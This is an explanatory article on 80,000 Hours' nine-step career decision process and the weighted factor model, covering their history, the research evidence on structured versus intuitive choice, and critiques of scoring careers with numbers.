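# 80,000 Hours' career decision process and the weighted factor model

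## How the decision process works and how it developed

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do good. It is named after the number of hours in a typical career (40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years). Benjamin Todd and the philosopher William MacAskill founded it after a lecture in 2011, at which five of about 30 listeners decided to change their plans. Donations now pay for more than 50 staff, who publish research and a podcast, run a job board and advise people one-on-one. According to the *Introduction* to its career guide, over 10 million people have read the advice and over 3,000 have reported changing career path as a result. The founders started from comparisons of health programmes in poor countries, but the organisation now focuses mostly on AI.

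80,000 Hours' career decision process is a procedure for choosing between specific options, such as two job offers. The current version is in *How to make career decisions*, a guide chapter that Todd (2026) published on 12 May. The weighted factor model is a more numerical method for the same kind of choice. A person rates each option on several factors, multiplies each rating by a weight for the factor's importance, and adds the results into one score. Other groups in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to look for the best ways of doing good, developed the model for their own decisions. The two methods share most of their early steps but differ in how they use arithmetic.

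### The nine steps

80,000 Hours offers its process as a replacement for the list of pros and cons. People who write such lists usually have two options in mind already, and they pile up points without deciding which matter most. They also stay at their desks when a conversation or a trial would settle more. The full process runs as follows:

1. Clarify the decision: what exactly to decide, and by when.
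2. Write down the 3–7 factors that matter most, in order of importance.
3. Generate more options.
4. Put the options in a rough order.
5. List the uncertainties that could most change that order.
6. Investigate them.
7. Make an overall assessment, perhaps with ratings and an outside opinion.
8. Check the result against gut feeling, and look for the cause of any unease.
9. Act: list the next few actions and when to take them.

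Todd particularly emphasizes the third step, which is a remedy for narrow framing. Narrow framing means considering too few options, goals or possible outcomes, and Chip and Dan Heath's book on decision research ranks it as the worst obstacle to good decisions. People often ask 80,000 Hours which of two options to choose, and by the end of the conversation they have several others that all seem to be better uses of their skills. Ruling out a great option too early is much worse than looking a little longer at a weak one. The prompts for finding more options are to imagine that none of the current ones is available or that money is no object, to ask other people what is missing, and to adjust an option that nearly works, for instance by negotiating remote work for a good job in the wrong city.

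### The five factors and the stages of a career

For the second step, 80,000 Hours supplies five standard factors, which readers can narrow or replace to suit their case. It advises against using more than seven, because a longer list is hard to keep in mind and probably means the reader has not prioritised enough. The factor to put first depends on the reader's career stage. *How to make your career plan*, the next chapter, describes three stages, which are exploring (most common at ages 18–24), building (24–34) and deploying (34 on).

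| Factor | What to estimate | When it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Career capital | How far the option speeds a person towards longer-term goals or opens other good options, through skills, connections, credentials, character and savings | Building |
| Immediate impact | How pressing the problem is, and how much a typical person in the job contributes to solving it | Deploying |
| Personal fit | How well the person would perform compared with the typical person in the job, after several years at it | Throughout |
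| Supportive conditions | How far the job meets other needs: engaging work, good colleagues, fair pay, location, other life goals | Throughout, with more room to bargain when deploying |
| Exploration value | Whether the option might be an outstanding long-term path that the person is unsure about and can test | Exploring |

The ages are only typical. A 40-year-old who changes fields may go back to exploring for a year or two, and a younger person may deploy at once if an unusually good opportunity turns up or if they think little time remains to have an effect. The factors also depend on the kind of decision. Someone comparing long-term destinations can drop career capital and exploration value, because these describe what a next step leads to.

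Immediate impact is rated for the *typical* person in a job, and personal fit then adjusts for the individual. In 80,000 Hours' *How to find the right career for you*, Todd multiplies average impact by fit to get expected impact. This implies that nobody should take a job they would do badly, however pressing the problem. Adding ratings does not have this implication, because a high rating on one factor can make up for a very low one on another.

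In an older page, *Reasoning behind our framework*, 80,000 Hours ranked the factors by stage in the same way (learning first, then career capital, then impact, with fit important throughout). But it called their relative importance its main uncertainty and said the question involved "several big judgement calls that are difficult to investigate empirically". Anyone who wants to turn the sequence into numbers has to make those judgements themselves.

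### Investigating, and when to stop

A rough ranking shows a person what they need to find out. The best question to ask is what would most likely make the current favourite the wrong choice. The uncertainties are often mundane, such as whether an application would succeed, whether the salary would cover student loans, or what people in the job do from hour to hour. 80,000 Hours describes an academic who had thought for some time about where to spend a sabbatical year but had never considered visiting the first choice for a week.

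Such tests differ greatly in price, so 80,000 Hours arranges them in a ladder, cheapest first, with a fresh look at the ranking after each rung. The version in *How to find the right career for you* is:

1. Read career reviews and research, and question a language model about the jobs (2–5 hours).
2. Speak to someone in the field (2 hours).
3. Speak to a friend for an outside view (2 hours).
4. Speak to three more people in the field and read one or two books (20 hours).
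5. Do a project, such as volunteering, a side project or a round of job applications (1–4 weeks).
6. Only then take on a work placement, an internship or graduate study (2–24 months).

The first four rungs together take less than a working week, and people who skip them can make expensive mistakes. Todd gives the example of someone who applies for a master's degree to try out economics, when they could have learned a good deal from a textbook or a single course. Applying for jobs is also a test, because employers have seen many people succeed and fail at the work and can usually judge an applicant's chances better than the applicant can.

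A person should stop investigating when their best guess no longer changes, or when they have used up the time they set aside. *How to make tough career decisions*, an earlier 80,000 Hours article on the same process, states the first condition more technically, as stopping when the value of the information is less than the cost of the test. Deciding on medical school may justify months of investigation, while a job that is easy to leave justifies far less. Someone who is still very unsure after finishing the ladder of tests may be right to go ahead, since trying the job is by then the most efficient way to learn more.

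### Outside opinions, bad outcomes and fallback plans

Other people can help with several of the steps by naming missing options and finding holes in the decision-maker's reasoning when it is explained aloud. In the earlier article, 80,000 Hours suggests asking them where the decision-maker is most likely to be wrong, which invites criticism more directly than asking what they think. To forecast success, Todd recommends asking experts in the field and averaging five or more predictions, because any single one is unreliable. 80,000 Hours also offers a planning template that readers can copy, fill in and send to friends for comments, and its staff give one-on-one advice. Someone with nobody to ask can imagine what they would tell a friend in the same position.

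In a pre-mortem, a person criticises their own plan by imagining that they took an option, failed and regretted it two years later, then working out what went wrong. In a "pre-party", they imagine that the option went far better than expected and work out why. 80,000 Hours also describes a more exact variant, which considers the top 5% of outcomes, the worst 5% and the median for each option. Weighting each scenario by its probability gives a rough expected value. For a job of a couple of years, though, the option with the best upside may beat the one with the best average if the downsides are similar, because a person can stay if things go well and leave if they do not. Options that risk burnout, bankruptcy or a ruined reputation should usually be ruled out, however much career capital they offer.

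The gut check comes after at least one night's sleep and ideally several days. 80,000 Hours considers instinct unreliable about which career will be best in the long run but fairly reliable about narrower matters, such as whether a future boss is trustworthy. Unease is therefore a reason to look for its source. It can help to imagine how the decision will feel after 10 minutes, 10 months and 10 years. If the feeling persists after repeated inquiry, the person has to judge, without a formula from the guide, whether it is a warning or just nerves about something new.

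A choice can still turn out badly, so the process leads into a plan with alternatives. Plan A is the best guess, Plan B is a set of nearby alternatives, and Plan Z is a temporary way to pay the bills if both fail, such as living on savings or returning to an old job. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Megan Cansfield, who hoped to work her way up in the US government and advise on international AI agreements. Her Plan B was strategic consulting on China or other security and public-sector work. Her Plan Z was corporate investigations, a field in which she had experience and which tends to do well in recessions. 80,000 Hours advises people whose Plan Z is unacceptable to change Plan A and build a safety net first. It also advises everyone to set a date 6 to 24 months ahead to review the plan.

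### Jess Binksmith's choice

The main worked example in the 2026 chapter is Jess Binksmith, a philosophy undergraduate at St Andrews. She had applied for master's programmes, as many of her peers had, and was also considering government. Rather than only comparing these two in a list of pros and cons, she looked for more options and added operations management, the work of keeping an organisation running, because she liked running student societies. Her instinct was to put impact first, but on reflection she ranked career capital highest because she was just starting out, with exploration value close behind because she was very unsure which path would suit her.

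That ordering made a one-year paid job at the student union, managing the university's sports clubs, look more attractive. It had seemed riskier than a master's degree, but it was an excellent test of operations work, and she could return to the degree a year later. She asked friends at the union and friends in graduate school about their days, and heard nothing alarming. When she checked her gut feeling, she was more excited about the union job, possibly because she had enjoyed running societies much more than writing essays alone. She took the job, loved it, and later joined 80,000 Hours, where she is now chief of staff.

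Todd's account of her story illustrates the steps without using any ratings or weights. A third option and a new order of priorities changed the decision. The story is weak evidence that the process works, since 80,000 Hours learned of it through her application for a job there, and nobody knows how the master's degree would have gone.

### From two factors to a book

80,000 Hours designed its first decision process in spring 2013. That July, after one-on-one conversations with around 100 people, it published a framework for comparing careers in *How to assess the impact of a career* (2013). The framework had two factors, immediate impact and career capital. The organisation later called immediate impact "role impact" and calculated it by multiplying the size of a person's contribution by the effectiveness of the cause. Career capital consisted of network, skills and "CV points". The framework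 left out personal fit because it compared career paths in the abstract. 80,000 Hours later explained that it added personal fit and exploration value when it extended the framework to individual decisions.

In 80,000 Hours' *Case study* (January 2014), one early user compared five options on 11 criteria, more than the present limit of seven. The first comprehensive write-up of the process came that September. As 80,000 Hours' *How to choose a career* summarises it, users list options and criteria, discard all but the best three to five options, rank those, name the biggest uncertainties, investigate and decide. Staff had noticed by then that some people overanalysed. An in-depth comparison of finance with consulting, for example, is wasted if someone receives offers only from finance firms. The accompanying 80,000 Hours' *Framework worksheet* had a table for scoring each option, with blank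 spaces for the user's own factors.

Todd's *The best way to make tough career decisions* (2015) appeared in August of that year. 80,000 Hours updated it in 2020, and it is now titled *How to make tough career decisions*. An online tool followed in November 2015. 80,000 Hours' *Our new tool can help you make the right career decision* (2015) describes it as a questionnaire that takes about 30 minutes, released after six months of trials in coaching sessions. A longer career planning process has since replaced the 2014 page. 80,000 Hours explains in *A new cause general career planning process* that it wrote the new process to fill a gap, because its main page from April 2019 had favoured specific problems and career paths over general advice.

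The 2026 chapter is part of Todd's complete revision of the career guide for a book, *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career That Does Good*. 80,000 Hours announced that Penguin Random House would publish the book on 26 May in the United States and 28 May in Britain. An edition that the organisation self-published in 2017 had reached about 60,000 readers.

### The weighted factor model

Early on, in a note to its July 2013 framework, 80,000 Hours suggested that readers could weight each factor, score their options and combine the results, and it planned to experiment with this approach. Other organisations turned the idea into a standard method.

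Suppose a person rates an option on *n* factors. Call the rating on factor *i* rᵢ and the weight of that factor wᵢ. The option's score is

S = Σ wᵢrᵢ, where Σ wᵢ = 1.

Because the weights sum to 1, the score stays on the same scale as the ratings, such as 1 to 5. The weights also set how much of a gain on one factor offsets a loss on another. *Weighted Factor Models (WFM) for Careers*, Effective Thesis' guide for people planning careers, gives an example with weights of 40% for impact, 30% for personal fit, 20% for salary and 10% for network. One extra point on impact then raises the score by 0.4, as much as two extra points on salary.

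A factor's influence depends on how widely its ratings vary as well as on its stated weight. If someone's ratings for one factor range widely while those for another are all fours and fives, the first will decide most of the ranking, even if its weight is lower. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Weighted Factor Model*, a research document from 2019/2020, recommends converting ratings to z-scores to prevent this. A z-score is the rating minus the average rating on that factor, divided by the standard deviation, so every factor has the same spread before the weights apply. 80,000 Hours had warned of the same problem in its 2013 note.

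80,000 Hours' current advice does not use the full weighted factor model. In the 2026 chapter, Todd has readers put their factors in order of importance and says they may score options from 1 to 5, but he gives no way of turning the order into weights and tells readers not to go unthinkingly with the highest score. In the earlier article, he suggests ratings from 1 to 10 and says it can be useful to add them up. Adding them ranks the options in the same order as a weighted factor model with equal weights, so a reader with five factors in effect gives each a weight of 0.2, even if they consider some more important than others. He warns there too against using the score blindly and calls it "mainly a means of probing your thinking". The online tool seems to involve even less arithmetic. *Make a decision*, its landing page, describes a series of questions about priorities, options and next steps.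 It doesn't mention weights, and it repeats that the tool "won't tell you what to do".

The name "weighted factor model" came from outside 80,000 Hours. In *Using a Spreadsheet to Make Good Decisions*, a post on the EA Forum, effective altruism's discussion site, Wildeford (2016) described a ten-step method with custom weights, which he said was not particularly novel and did not yet call a weighted factor model. He and his colleagues had used it to choose which charity to start. They spent one month of a six-month project on the criteria, scored 30 possible programmes and dropped 22. A commenter who called 80,000 Hours' process "our process" noted that the two methods were similar, but that 80,000 Hours had people list options before criteria because they found it too abstract to define criteria first. In the nine-step process of 2026, the criteria come first.

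Charity Entrepreneurship, which grew out of that project and helps people found charities, was using the term by 2019. It later republished a revised version of Wildeford's post as *Weighted Factor Modelling*. By October 2024 the EA Forum had a topic entry, *Weighted factor models*, which defines the method by its pre-defined weights and lists career choice among its uses. A commenter on *Prioritisation a beginner's guide* reports that applicants to Charity Entrepreneurship's incubation programme have to submit such a model of their own possible careers. For its own research, Charity Entrepreneurship used the model as one of four methods and expected to give it between a quarter and a half of the weight in the final judgement.

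## The case for structure over gut feeling

80,000 Hours argues for a structured process by pointing to the mistakes people make without one. Most people compare the options in front of them in general terms and then go with how they feel. They rarely ask which options they have missed. A high starting salary, their friends' opinions or the office ping-pong tables can sway them, and they forget to ask how engaging the work will be hour by hour. Instinct does little to correct these errors, because people get few chances to learn which careers turn out well.

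Most of the research behind this argument is about managers choosing strategies and employers choosing staff. The argument's weak point is that the findings may not apply to someone choosing a job.

### More than one option

The figures on narrow framing come largely from Paul Nutt, a management researcher who studied decisions in organisations. In *How Decision Makers Evaluate Alternatives and the Influence of Complexity*, Nutt (1998) examined 317 strategic decisions, recording whether managers evaluated their alternatives by analysis, judgement, bargaining or subjective inference, and how many alternatives and criteria they considered. According to 80,000 Hours, organisations adopted choices more often, and people found them less disappointing, when managers had considered more than one alternative. In a similar study from 1993, considering several alternatives could often double the adoption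 rate. Chip and Dan Heath's book cites failure rates from Nutt's research of 52% for decisions about a single option and 32% for decisions with at least two.

Adoption is a poor measure of a decision's quality, since a firm can carry out a bad plan. Similarly, accepting a job doesn't show that it was the right one. Nutt also didn't assign managers to consider one option or several, so those who compared more may have had more time, or no powerful colleague pushing a favourite idea.

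Nutt's work also complicates 80,000 Hours' advice. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) cite the same 1998 study as evidence that using a wider set of criteria leads to better decisions and that firms often use too few, whereas 80,000 Hours caps its list at seven. In *Making Strategic Choices*, Nutt (2002) found that decisions succeeded more often when managers matched their approach to the task, using analysis for some tasks and judgement, bargaining or inspiration for others. Managers failed to do this in nearly six out of ten cases.

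### What the hiring studies found

80,000 Hours' main example in its case for rating options is a medical school's admissions process. In 1979 the Texas legislature made the University of Texas take 50 extra medical students late in the admissions season, after the school had interviewed and ranked about 800 applicants and filled its first 150 places from the top 350. The extra students came from near the bottom of the ranking. Richard DeVaul and colleagues (1987) followed both groups over five years of training and found no significant difference in drop-out, failure or honours. The 50 students the committee had ranked highest did no better than the 50 it had initially rejected. Academic record and background explained only about 28% of the difference in how the committee had rated the groups, so most of the difference came from the impressions of interviewers and committee members.

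The study is a striking natural experiment, but it is small. Comparing 50 people with 50 others will reliably detect only a difference of more than half a standard deviation, so the interviews could have had a modest value that DeVaul's team missed. They could also have picked up qualities that grades do not measure. In *Comparison of communication skills between medical students*, a 2012 study at the Karolinska Institutet in Sweden, Dahlin, Söderberg and colleagues likewise found no academic difference between students admitted by interview and those admitted on grades, but their results suggested that interviews may keep out some poor communicators.

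Experiments help explain why interviews fail. Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013), in *Belief in the unstructured interview*, had students predict other students' grades from their past grades and course schedules. Some predictions also drew on a free-form interview, which made them less accurate. Interviewers formed confident impressions even of interviewees who were secretly answering at random, and participants said they would rather have an interview with random answers than no interview. Dana and colleagues call this "sensemaking", in which people build a coherent story out of whatever they hear and then neglect better information.

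Structured interviews predict job performance better than unstructured ones. The interviewer asks every candidate the same questions and rates the answers on a few traits that the job requires. Researchers measure a selection method's validity as the correlation between candidates' scores and their later job performance. Employers see only how the people they hired perform, which narrows the range of scores and lowers the correlation, so meta-analyses correct for it. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) showed that earlier corrections were often too large.

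| Type of interview | Schmidt and Hunter's estimate (1998) | Sackett and colleagues' estimate (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Structured | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Unstructured | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Both estimates fell, but the gap between them grew, and structured interviews now rank first among the common selection methods. But a correlation of 0.42 explains only about 18% of the variation in performance. Results also differ greatly between settings. In their 2023 follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues put the plausible range for structured interviews at roughly 0.18 to 0.66. Some researchers reject the new corrections, though that dispute mostly concerns tests of mental ability. In the *New York Times*, Dana calls interviews that ask everyone the same questions "modestly more predictive of job success".

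Structure improves decisions partly because it reduces the influence of irrelevant factors. In a meta-analysis that 80,000 Hours cites, Michael Aamodt and colleagues (2006) found that cues such as attractiveness, weight and race influenced ratings half as much in structured interviews as in unstructured ones.

80,000 Hours notes that the interviewer still makes the final decision, whatever the total score. Hiring research gives less support to this part of its position. Nathan Kuncel and colleagues (2013) compared experts who combined information about candidates in their heads with formulas that combined the same information. The formulas' predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with job performance, compared with 0.28 for the experts' predictions. If the analogy with hiring holds, this is a reason to add up the ratings, a step that 80,000 Hours leaves optional.

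The validity figures also help explain why the number of options matters so much. Suppose the true values of possible jobs are normally distributed and a person's assessments correlate with them at *r*. The job that looks best out of *n* will then, on average, be *r* × *m* standard deviations better than a typical one, where *m* is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution (0.56 for two options, 1.54 for ten).

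| | Two options | Ten options |
|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| *r* = 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

In the model, choosing among ten options with poor judgment gives a better result than choosing between two with good judgment. This fits 80,000 Hours' view that generating options is usually the most useful step. The model somewhat overstates the benefit of long lists, because the tenth option a person thinks of is often worse than the first. Nobody knows how accurately people judge their own future jobs, which is the model's *r*.

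### From judging candidates to judging jobs

80,000 Hours reasons that if structure works best in hiring, "it's probably what works best for job-seekers picking where ...". DeVaul's study gives this inference little support. It shows that one school's interviews failed to predict performance, but it had no group of applicants rated factor by factor. It therefore cannot show that such ratings would have predicted performance better, let alone that they would help applicants choose between schools.

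The research on structured interviews does make that comparison, but structured interviewers collect the same information about every candidate as well as giving scores. They are often trained and have written standards for each score. Someone who sits at a desk and gives three jobs marks out of five uses a similar scale but hasn't asked the same questions about each job. Asking someone at each employer the same questions and rating the answers straight afterwards would be closer to a structured interview.

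Large employers can also learn from results, because they hire many people for similar jobs and can check which traits went with good work. Most people choose a job only a few times, and no study has tested whether 80,000 Hours' five factors predict how those choices turn out. An interviewer's liking for a candidate is mostly noise, but a job-seeker's liking for the work is part of what makes the job good, and it probably helps them do the job well.

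People forget what matters to them, and this part of the analogy holds despite these differences. Bond and colleagues asked participants to list their objectives for a decision and then pick out the relevant ones from a longer list. Participants had left out nearly half of the objectives they later recognised as their own, and they rated the missing ones almost as important as those they had thought of. A standard list of factors guards against such gaps, even without numbers.

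### When to trust the gut

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein disagreed for years about expert intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that it can be trusted only when the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the person has had long practice with good feedback. Chess players and experienced firefighters meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or forecast distant political events do not, although they may feel just as sure. Kahneman and Klein concluded that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right.

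80,000 Hours advises against relying on gut feeling for long-term career choices because people get too little practice and feedback to develop reliable intuitions about them. A person makes few such choices, waits years for the result and never sees how the alternatives would have gone. The process still includes a gut check because people have had plenty of practice at narrower judgements, such as whether to trust a boss, and may have noticed a problem they cannot yet put into words.

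The support for this division of labour is mostly informal. 80,000 Hours reports that people describing their biggest career mistakes often recall overriding a bad feeling because of a rational argument or a prestigious role. But asking about mistakes misses people who ignored a bad feeling and then did well. Research on managers adds little, because very few empirical studies have examined intuition in strategic decisions, according to *Intuition in Strategic Decision Making*. Even the example of the boss is doubtful, because a pleasant chat with a future manager is an unstructured interview, the setting in which Dana's participants became confident without good reason. The candidate could learn more by talking to former employees.

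Other experiments suggest that analysis can do harm. Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler (1991) had students taste and rate five strawberry jams. The students' ratings correlated with expert rankings at 0.55 when they only tasted the jams, but at 0.11 when they wrote down their reasons before rating them. In a second experiment, which is closer to career choice, students chose university courses. Those who analysed their reasons, or who rated how each piece of information affected them, were less likely to pick the courses that former students had rated highly. Wilson and Schooler proposed that people focus on reasons that are easy to state, which may not be the ones that matter, and then shift their preferences to match.

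This warning applies to anyone filling in a table of ratings, but it applies most to matters of taste, where a first reaction contains much of the relevant information. Unlike someone rating jams they have just tasted, a student comparing a career in policy with one in research has usually tried neither, so they have no such reaction for analysis to distort.

There is little good evidence that people choose better on complex matters when they stop thinking about them. Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues (2006) gave participants a dozen facts about each of four cars. People who then did a distracting task picked the best car more often than those who spent the time deliberating. Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues (2015) repeated the experiment with 399 participants and found no such advantage. They also conducted a meta-analysis and traced the earlier positive results to small studies. This weakens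 one of the two reasons 80,000 Hours gives for waiting several days before deciding, that the gut needs time to process the decision. The other reason, that a person's mood will have changed, does not depend on unconscious thought.

### Evidence from career decisions

Itamar Gati, Reuma Gadassi and Naama Shemesh (2006) followed up users of *Making Better Career Decisions*, an Israeli computer program. A user states which aspects of work matter to them, what level of each they would like and how far they would compromise. The program then eliminates occupations that fall outside those limits, starting with the most important aspect. The researchers interviewed 70 of the original 123 users six years after they had used the program. Of those working in an occupation it had recommended, 84% were highly satisfied with their choice, compared with 38% of the rest.

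That is a large difference over an unusually long period, but the users chose whether to follow the program. Those who already knew what they wanted may have given it clearer answers and might have found satisfying work without it. The method also differs from 80,000 Hours' because it eliminates options with an unacceptable level of one factor, even if they rate highly on another.

Trials of career counselling test a broader kind of help. In a meta-analysis, Steven Brown and Nancy Ryan Krane (2000) identified five components that were associated with better results: written exercises, individual feedback, information about the world of work, role models, and help building support from other people. The average effect rose from 0.22 standard deviations with none of these components to 0.45 with one, 0.61 with two and 0.99 with three. 80,000 Hours offers something like most of them through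 its planning template, its advice calls and its encouragement to talk to people in the field. Susan Whiston and colleagues (2017) repeated the meta-analysis with newer studies and found an average effect of about 0.35, with support from a counsellor the most important component. Someone who works through the steps alone might therefore gain less than someone who discusses them with an adviser.

Most of these studies measured how decided or confident people felt soon afterwards, but a person can feel very confident about a poor choice. The programmes also tend to combine several components, so comparing them cannot isolate what written exercises add. None of the trials tested ratings and weights separately.

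One randomised experiment did measure how people felt about their lives after a decision, although it didn't test a method of deciding. The economist Steven Levitt (2021) invited people who were stuck on a major choice, such as whether to quit a job, to settle it with a coin toss. Those assigned by the toss to make a change were much more likely to make one, and six months later they were happier than those assigned to stay put. The participants were volunteers who were already torn, so the result is weak evidence about people content in their jobs. It is consistent with 80,000 Hours' warning that the worst career decisions are often those a person never considers making. It also suggests that any procedure that ends in a decision may help someone who has been stuck for a long time, whether or not it identifies the better option.

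### Fifty options and a decision tool

Kit Harris, a former derivatives trader, reassessed his career in late 2018 while working at the Centre for Effective Altruism. Over two weeks he gathered about 50 ideas, including jobs in operations, research, AI and grantmaking. Choosing one next step from so many seemed overwhelming until he ranked them very roughly by promise, which he says he would not have done so early without 80,000 Hours' online decision tool. After more conversations he narrowed the list to ten and estimated how likely he was to end up choosing each one. He explored about four of them briefly, for instance by talking to someone in a similar role or starting an application, and about four more in depth, through small projects, work tests and contract work. Two months after making these estimates, he was quite confident that he could contribute most at Effective Giving UK, now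 Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors.

He took a job there and stayed for more than five years. According to The Org's *Kit Harris*, he moved to METR, which evaluates AI systems, in March 2024. He led grant investigations in AI and biosecurity at Longview, according to his METR page.

The account shows that the process can handle a long list, and that even a crude ranking can get a person to start investigating. It cannot show that Harris chose better than he would have without the process. He had a strong record and enough contacts to try out several organisations in a few months, which most people could not do. The story also reached a wider audience because it went well. Lynette Bye, a productivity coach, brainstormed more than 25 examples for a collection of career stories and picked the best, including his.

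Harris didn't score separate factors in the ranking. Bye did in her own 2023 career review, rating about 30 ideas from 1 to 5 for personal fit, impact and skill-building. She didn't find this very useful, and learned more from pitching news outlets and applying for a journalism fellowship, which she later took.

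## The case against scoring careers with numbers

Bye learned little from her ratings, but a table of scores can also mislead. David Manheim, a researcher who writes about effective altruism, showed in an EA Forum post that someone with fixed priorities can get opposite answers from the same table, depending on what its numbers stand for.

### Ratings and quantities

Manheim imagines a person who gives family and their own happiness a weight of 45% each. The remaining 10% goes to beneficence, the good they do for the wider world, much as some people give a tenth of their income to charity. They can choose between an "effective career", which addresses a global need, and an office job, which helps the world only through donations.

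| | Family (45%) | Happiness (45%) | Beneficence (10%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective career, rated out of 10 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 3.15 |
| Office job, rated out of 10 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Effective career, estimated impact | 3 | 2 | 1,000 | 102.25 |
| Office job, estimated impact | 9 | 9 | 1 | 8.2 |

Manheim's post gives 102.5 for the third score, a slip that does not affect the ranking. The two calculations differ in only one cell. The 9 is a rating of how much the person favours the effective career on that factor, and the 1,000 is an estimate of how much more good it does than the office job. If family and happiness keep equal weights, beneficence needs at least 45% of the total weight for the effective career to win on ratings, but only 0.65% for it to win on estimated impact.

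Manheim objects to the inference that anyone who gives real weight to doing good must let it decide everything. He does not conclude that scoring is useless or that the second calculation is confused. The inference holds only on a strongly utilitarian view, in which other people's benefit counts against one's own. Someone who gives 10% of their income to a very effective charity does not owe it more because it is so effective. He also thinks real sacrifices are rarely this large, since charities usually pay only a fraction less than other employers and are often as good to work for. An effective career is therefore a reasonable trade-off for many people, and so is a normal job with donations. In the comments, one reader doubted that anyone recommends a job with a happiness rating of two. Another commenter had seen a few people burn out in jobs they disliked, and several look for AI safety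 work they did not enjoy because they had heard it was the most important problem.

The example involves two meanings of "weight". A tithe is a budget, which limits how much a person gives up. A weight in a weighted sum is an exchange rate and sets no such limit, so a large enough number on one factor outweighs everything else. A fixed scale such as 1 to 5 prevents this, but it also hides real differences if one job does a hundred times as much good as another. Logarithms are a compromise. Replacing 1,000 and 1 with their base-10 logarithms, 3 and 0, puts the office job ahead again, by 8.1 to 2.55. How far a thousandfold difference in impact should count against family life is a moral question, and anyone who picks a scale is answering it, whether or not they notice.

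### Sums and products

Adding ratings can also hide a serious weakness in a job. Suppose one job rates 5 for potential impact and 1 for personal fit, while another rates 3 for both. Both sums are 6, but the products are 5 and 9. If impact depends on both the opportunity and the person's ability to use it, the second job is better.

80,000 Hours avoids the tie by multiplying impact by fit, and in 80,000 Hours' *What should you look for in a job?* fit also affects how much career capital a person gains. The EA Forum entry on the framework describes the whole formula, in which three factors add up and fit multiplies the result:

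(career capital + role impact + supportive conditions) × personal fit

A job rated 4, 5 and 4 on the first three factors and 2 for fit beats one rated 3, 3 and 3 with 4 for fit by 15 to 13 if all the ratings are added. Under the formula, which multiplies the sum of the first three ratings by fit, the second job wins by 36 to 26. A reader who scores the five factors in the 2026 chapter and adds them leaves out this multiplication.

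Multiplying ratings makes sense only if a 4 means twice as much as a 2, and few people rate jobs that carefully. On a scale from 1 to 10, a job with 10 for impact and 2 for fit beats one with 6 and 3, by 20 to 18. If the same scale is numbered from 0 to 9, each rating drops by one and the first job loses, by 9 to 10. Multiplying by fit also suits some factors better than others, because being good at a job doesn't shorten the commute.

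Adding scores is equivalent to multiplying the quantities they represent if each extra point stands for the same multiple. If every point means a doubling, for example, ratings of 5 and 1 are as good as 3 and 3. In an exchange with Arden Koehler, 80,000 Hours' website director, a commenter pointed out that the organisation's former scores for global problems were in effect logarithms of a problem's importance, tractability and neglectedness, so adding them gave the logarithm of cost-effectiveness. Someone who does not want to think in logarithms can instead set a minimum for each factor and discard any job that falls below one before adding the scores.

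### Double counting and z-scores

The choice of factors can distort a score before anyone rates a job. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a table that lists both starting salary and salary in five years, which are so closely related that earnings count twice. If earnings were one of five equally weighted factors, splitting them into two factors of the same weight would raise their share of the total from a fifth to a third.

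80,000 Hours recommends using factors that are fairly independent, but its own list has some overlap. It puts savings under career capital and pay under supportive conditions, so a well-paid job can score higher on both for the same benefit. The usual remedy is to merge such factors or divide one weight between them. Most people don't need their factors to be fully independent, though. Well-paid jobs may also tend to have good colleagues, but someone who values both for their own sake should count both, because they are separate benefits.

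Converting ratings to z-scores, which stops widely spread factors from dominating, creates another problem. A z-score measures each option against the others on the list, so adding an option can reorder the rest. In this invented example, salary and fit have equal weights:

| Job | Salary | Fit (out of 10) | Score without D | Score with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £60,000 | 6 | 0.61 | −0.23 |
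| B | £40,000 | 7 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
| C | £50,000 | 5 | −0.61 | −0.99 |
| D | £250,000 | 6 | – | 0.86 |

Suppose a person scores three jobs and A comes out best. They then add D, a long shot with a huge salary, and B overtakes A although neither job has changed. D's salary increases the spread of salaries so much that A's £20,000 lead over B shrinks from 2.4 standard deviations to 0.2. If the person doesn't get D, they will take B, whereas they would have taken A had they never heard of D. This is especially awkward for 80,000 Hours' process, which encourages people to keep adding ambitious options.

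The best remedy takes more care than most people put into a career table. The person fixes the ends of each scale in advance, for instance by scoring a £30,000 salary as 1 and an £80,000 salary as 5, so that adding options doesn't change the order of the existing ones. They then set the weights by asking how much a move from the bottom to the top of each scale is worth to them, which also keeps a factor's spread from changing its influence without their noticing.

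### Careers on a par

The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that the values of two careers often have no numerical order. Better arithmetic does not help in those cases. The main career example in her *Hard Choices* (2017) is a choice between law, which offers financial security, and philosophy, which offers intellectual excitement.

Suppose a person judges that neither a career in law nor one in philosophy is better for them overall. The law firm then offers a slightly higher salary. This improves the law career, but the person may reasonably still think it is no better than philosophy. If the two careers had been exactly equal before, the raise would have made law better, so they were not equal, even though neither was better.

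Chang argues that more information doesn't always settle which option is better. Someone who has just tasted a lemon sorbet and an apple pie has all the information they need to compare the tastes, but can still find that neither tastes better to them, even after adding whipped cream to the pie. Chang also rejects the idea that such options are incomparable, because then nobody could choose between them rationally. She concludes that they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Options on a par are similar in overall value but differ greatly in kind.

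A weighted factor model cannot represent two careers as on a par, because one total is always higher than, lower than or equal to another. If two careers tie, any raise that improves one's salary rating puts it ahead. Chang denies that a career must be better overall if it is better in one respect and on a par in all the others. She also doubts that "goodness as a career" has units in which the satisfactions of philosophy could be 1.18 times as great as the security of law.

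Philosophers dispute whether parity exists. *Parity and Comparability* argues that Chang may beg the question when she rules out incomparability, because she relies on a principle that already leaves little room for it. Others think it is indeterminate which option is better. A person with two job offers doesn't need to settle this dispute, because on any of these views a lead of 0.1 may not show that one job is better.

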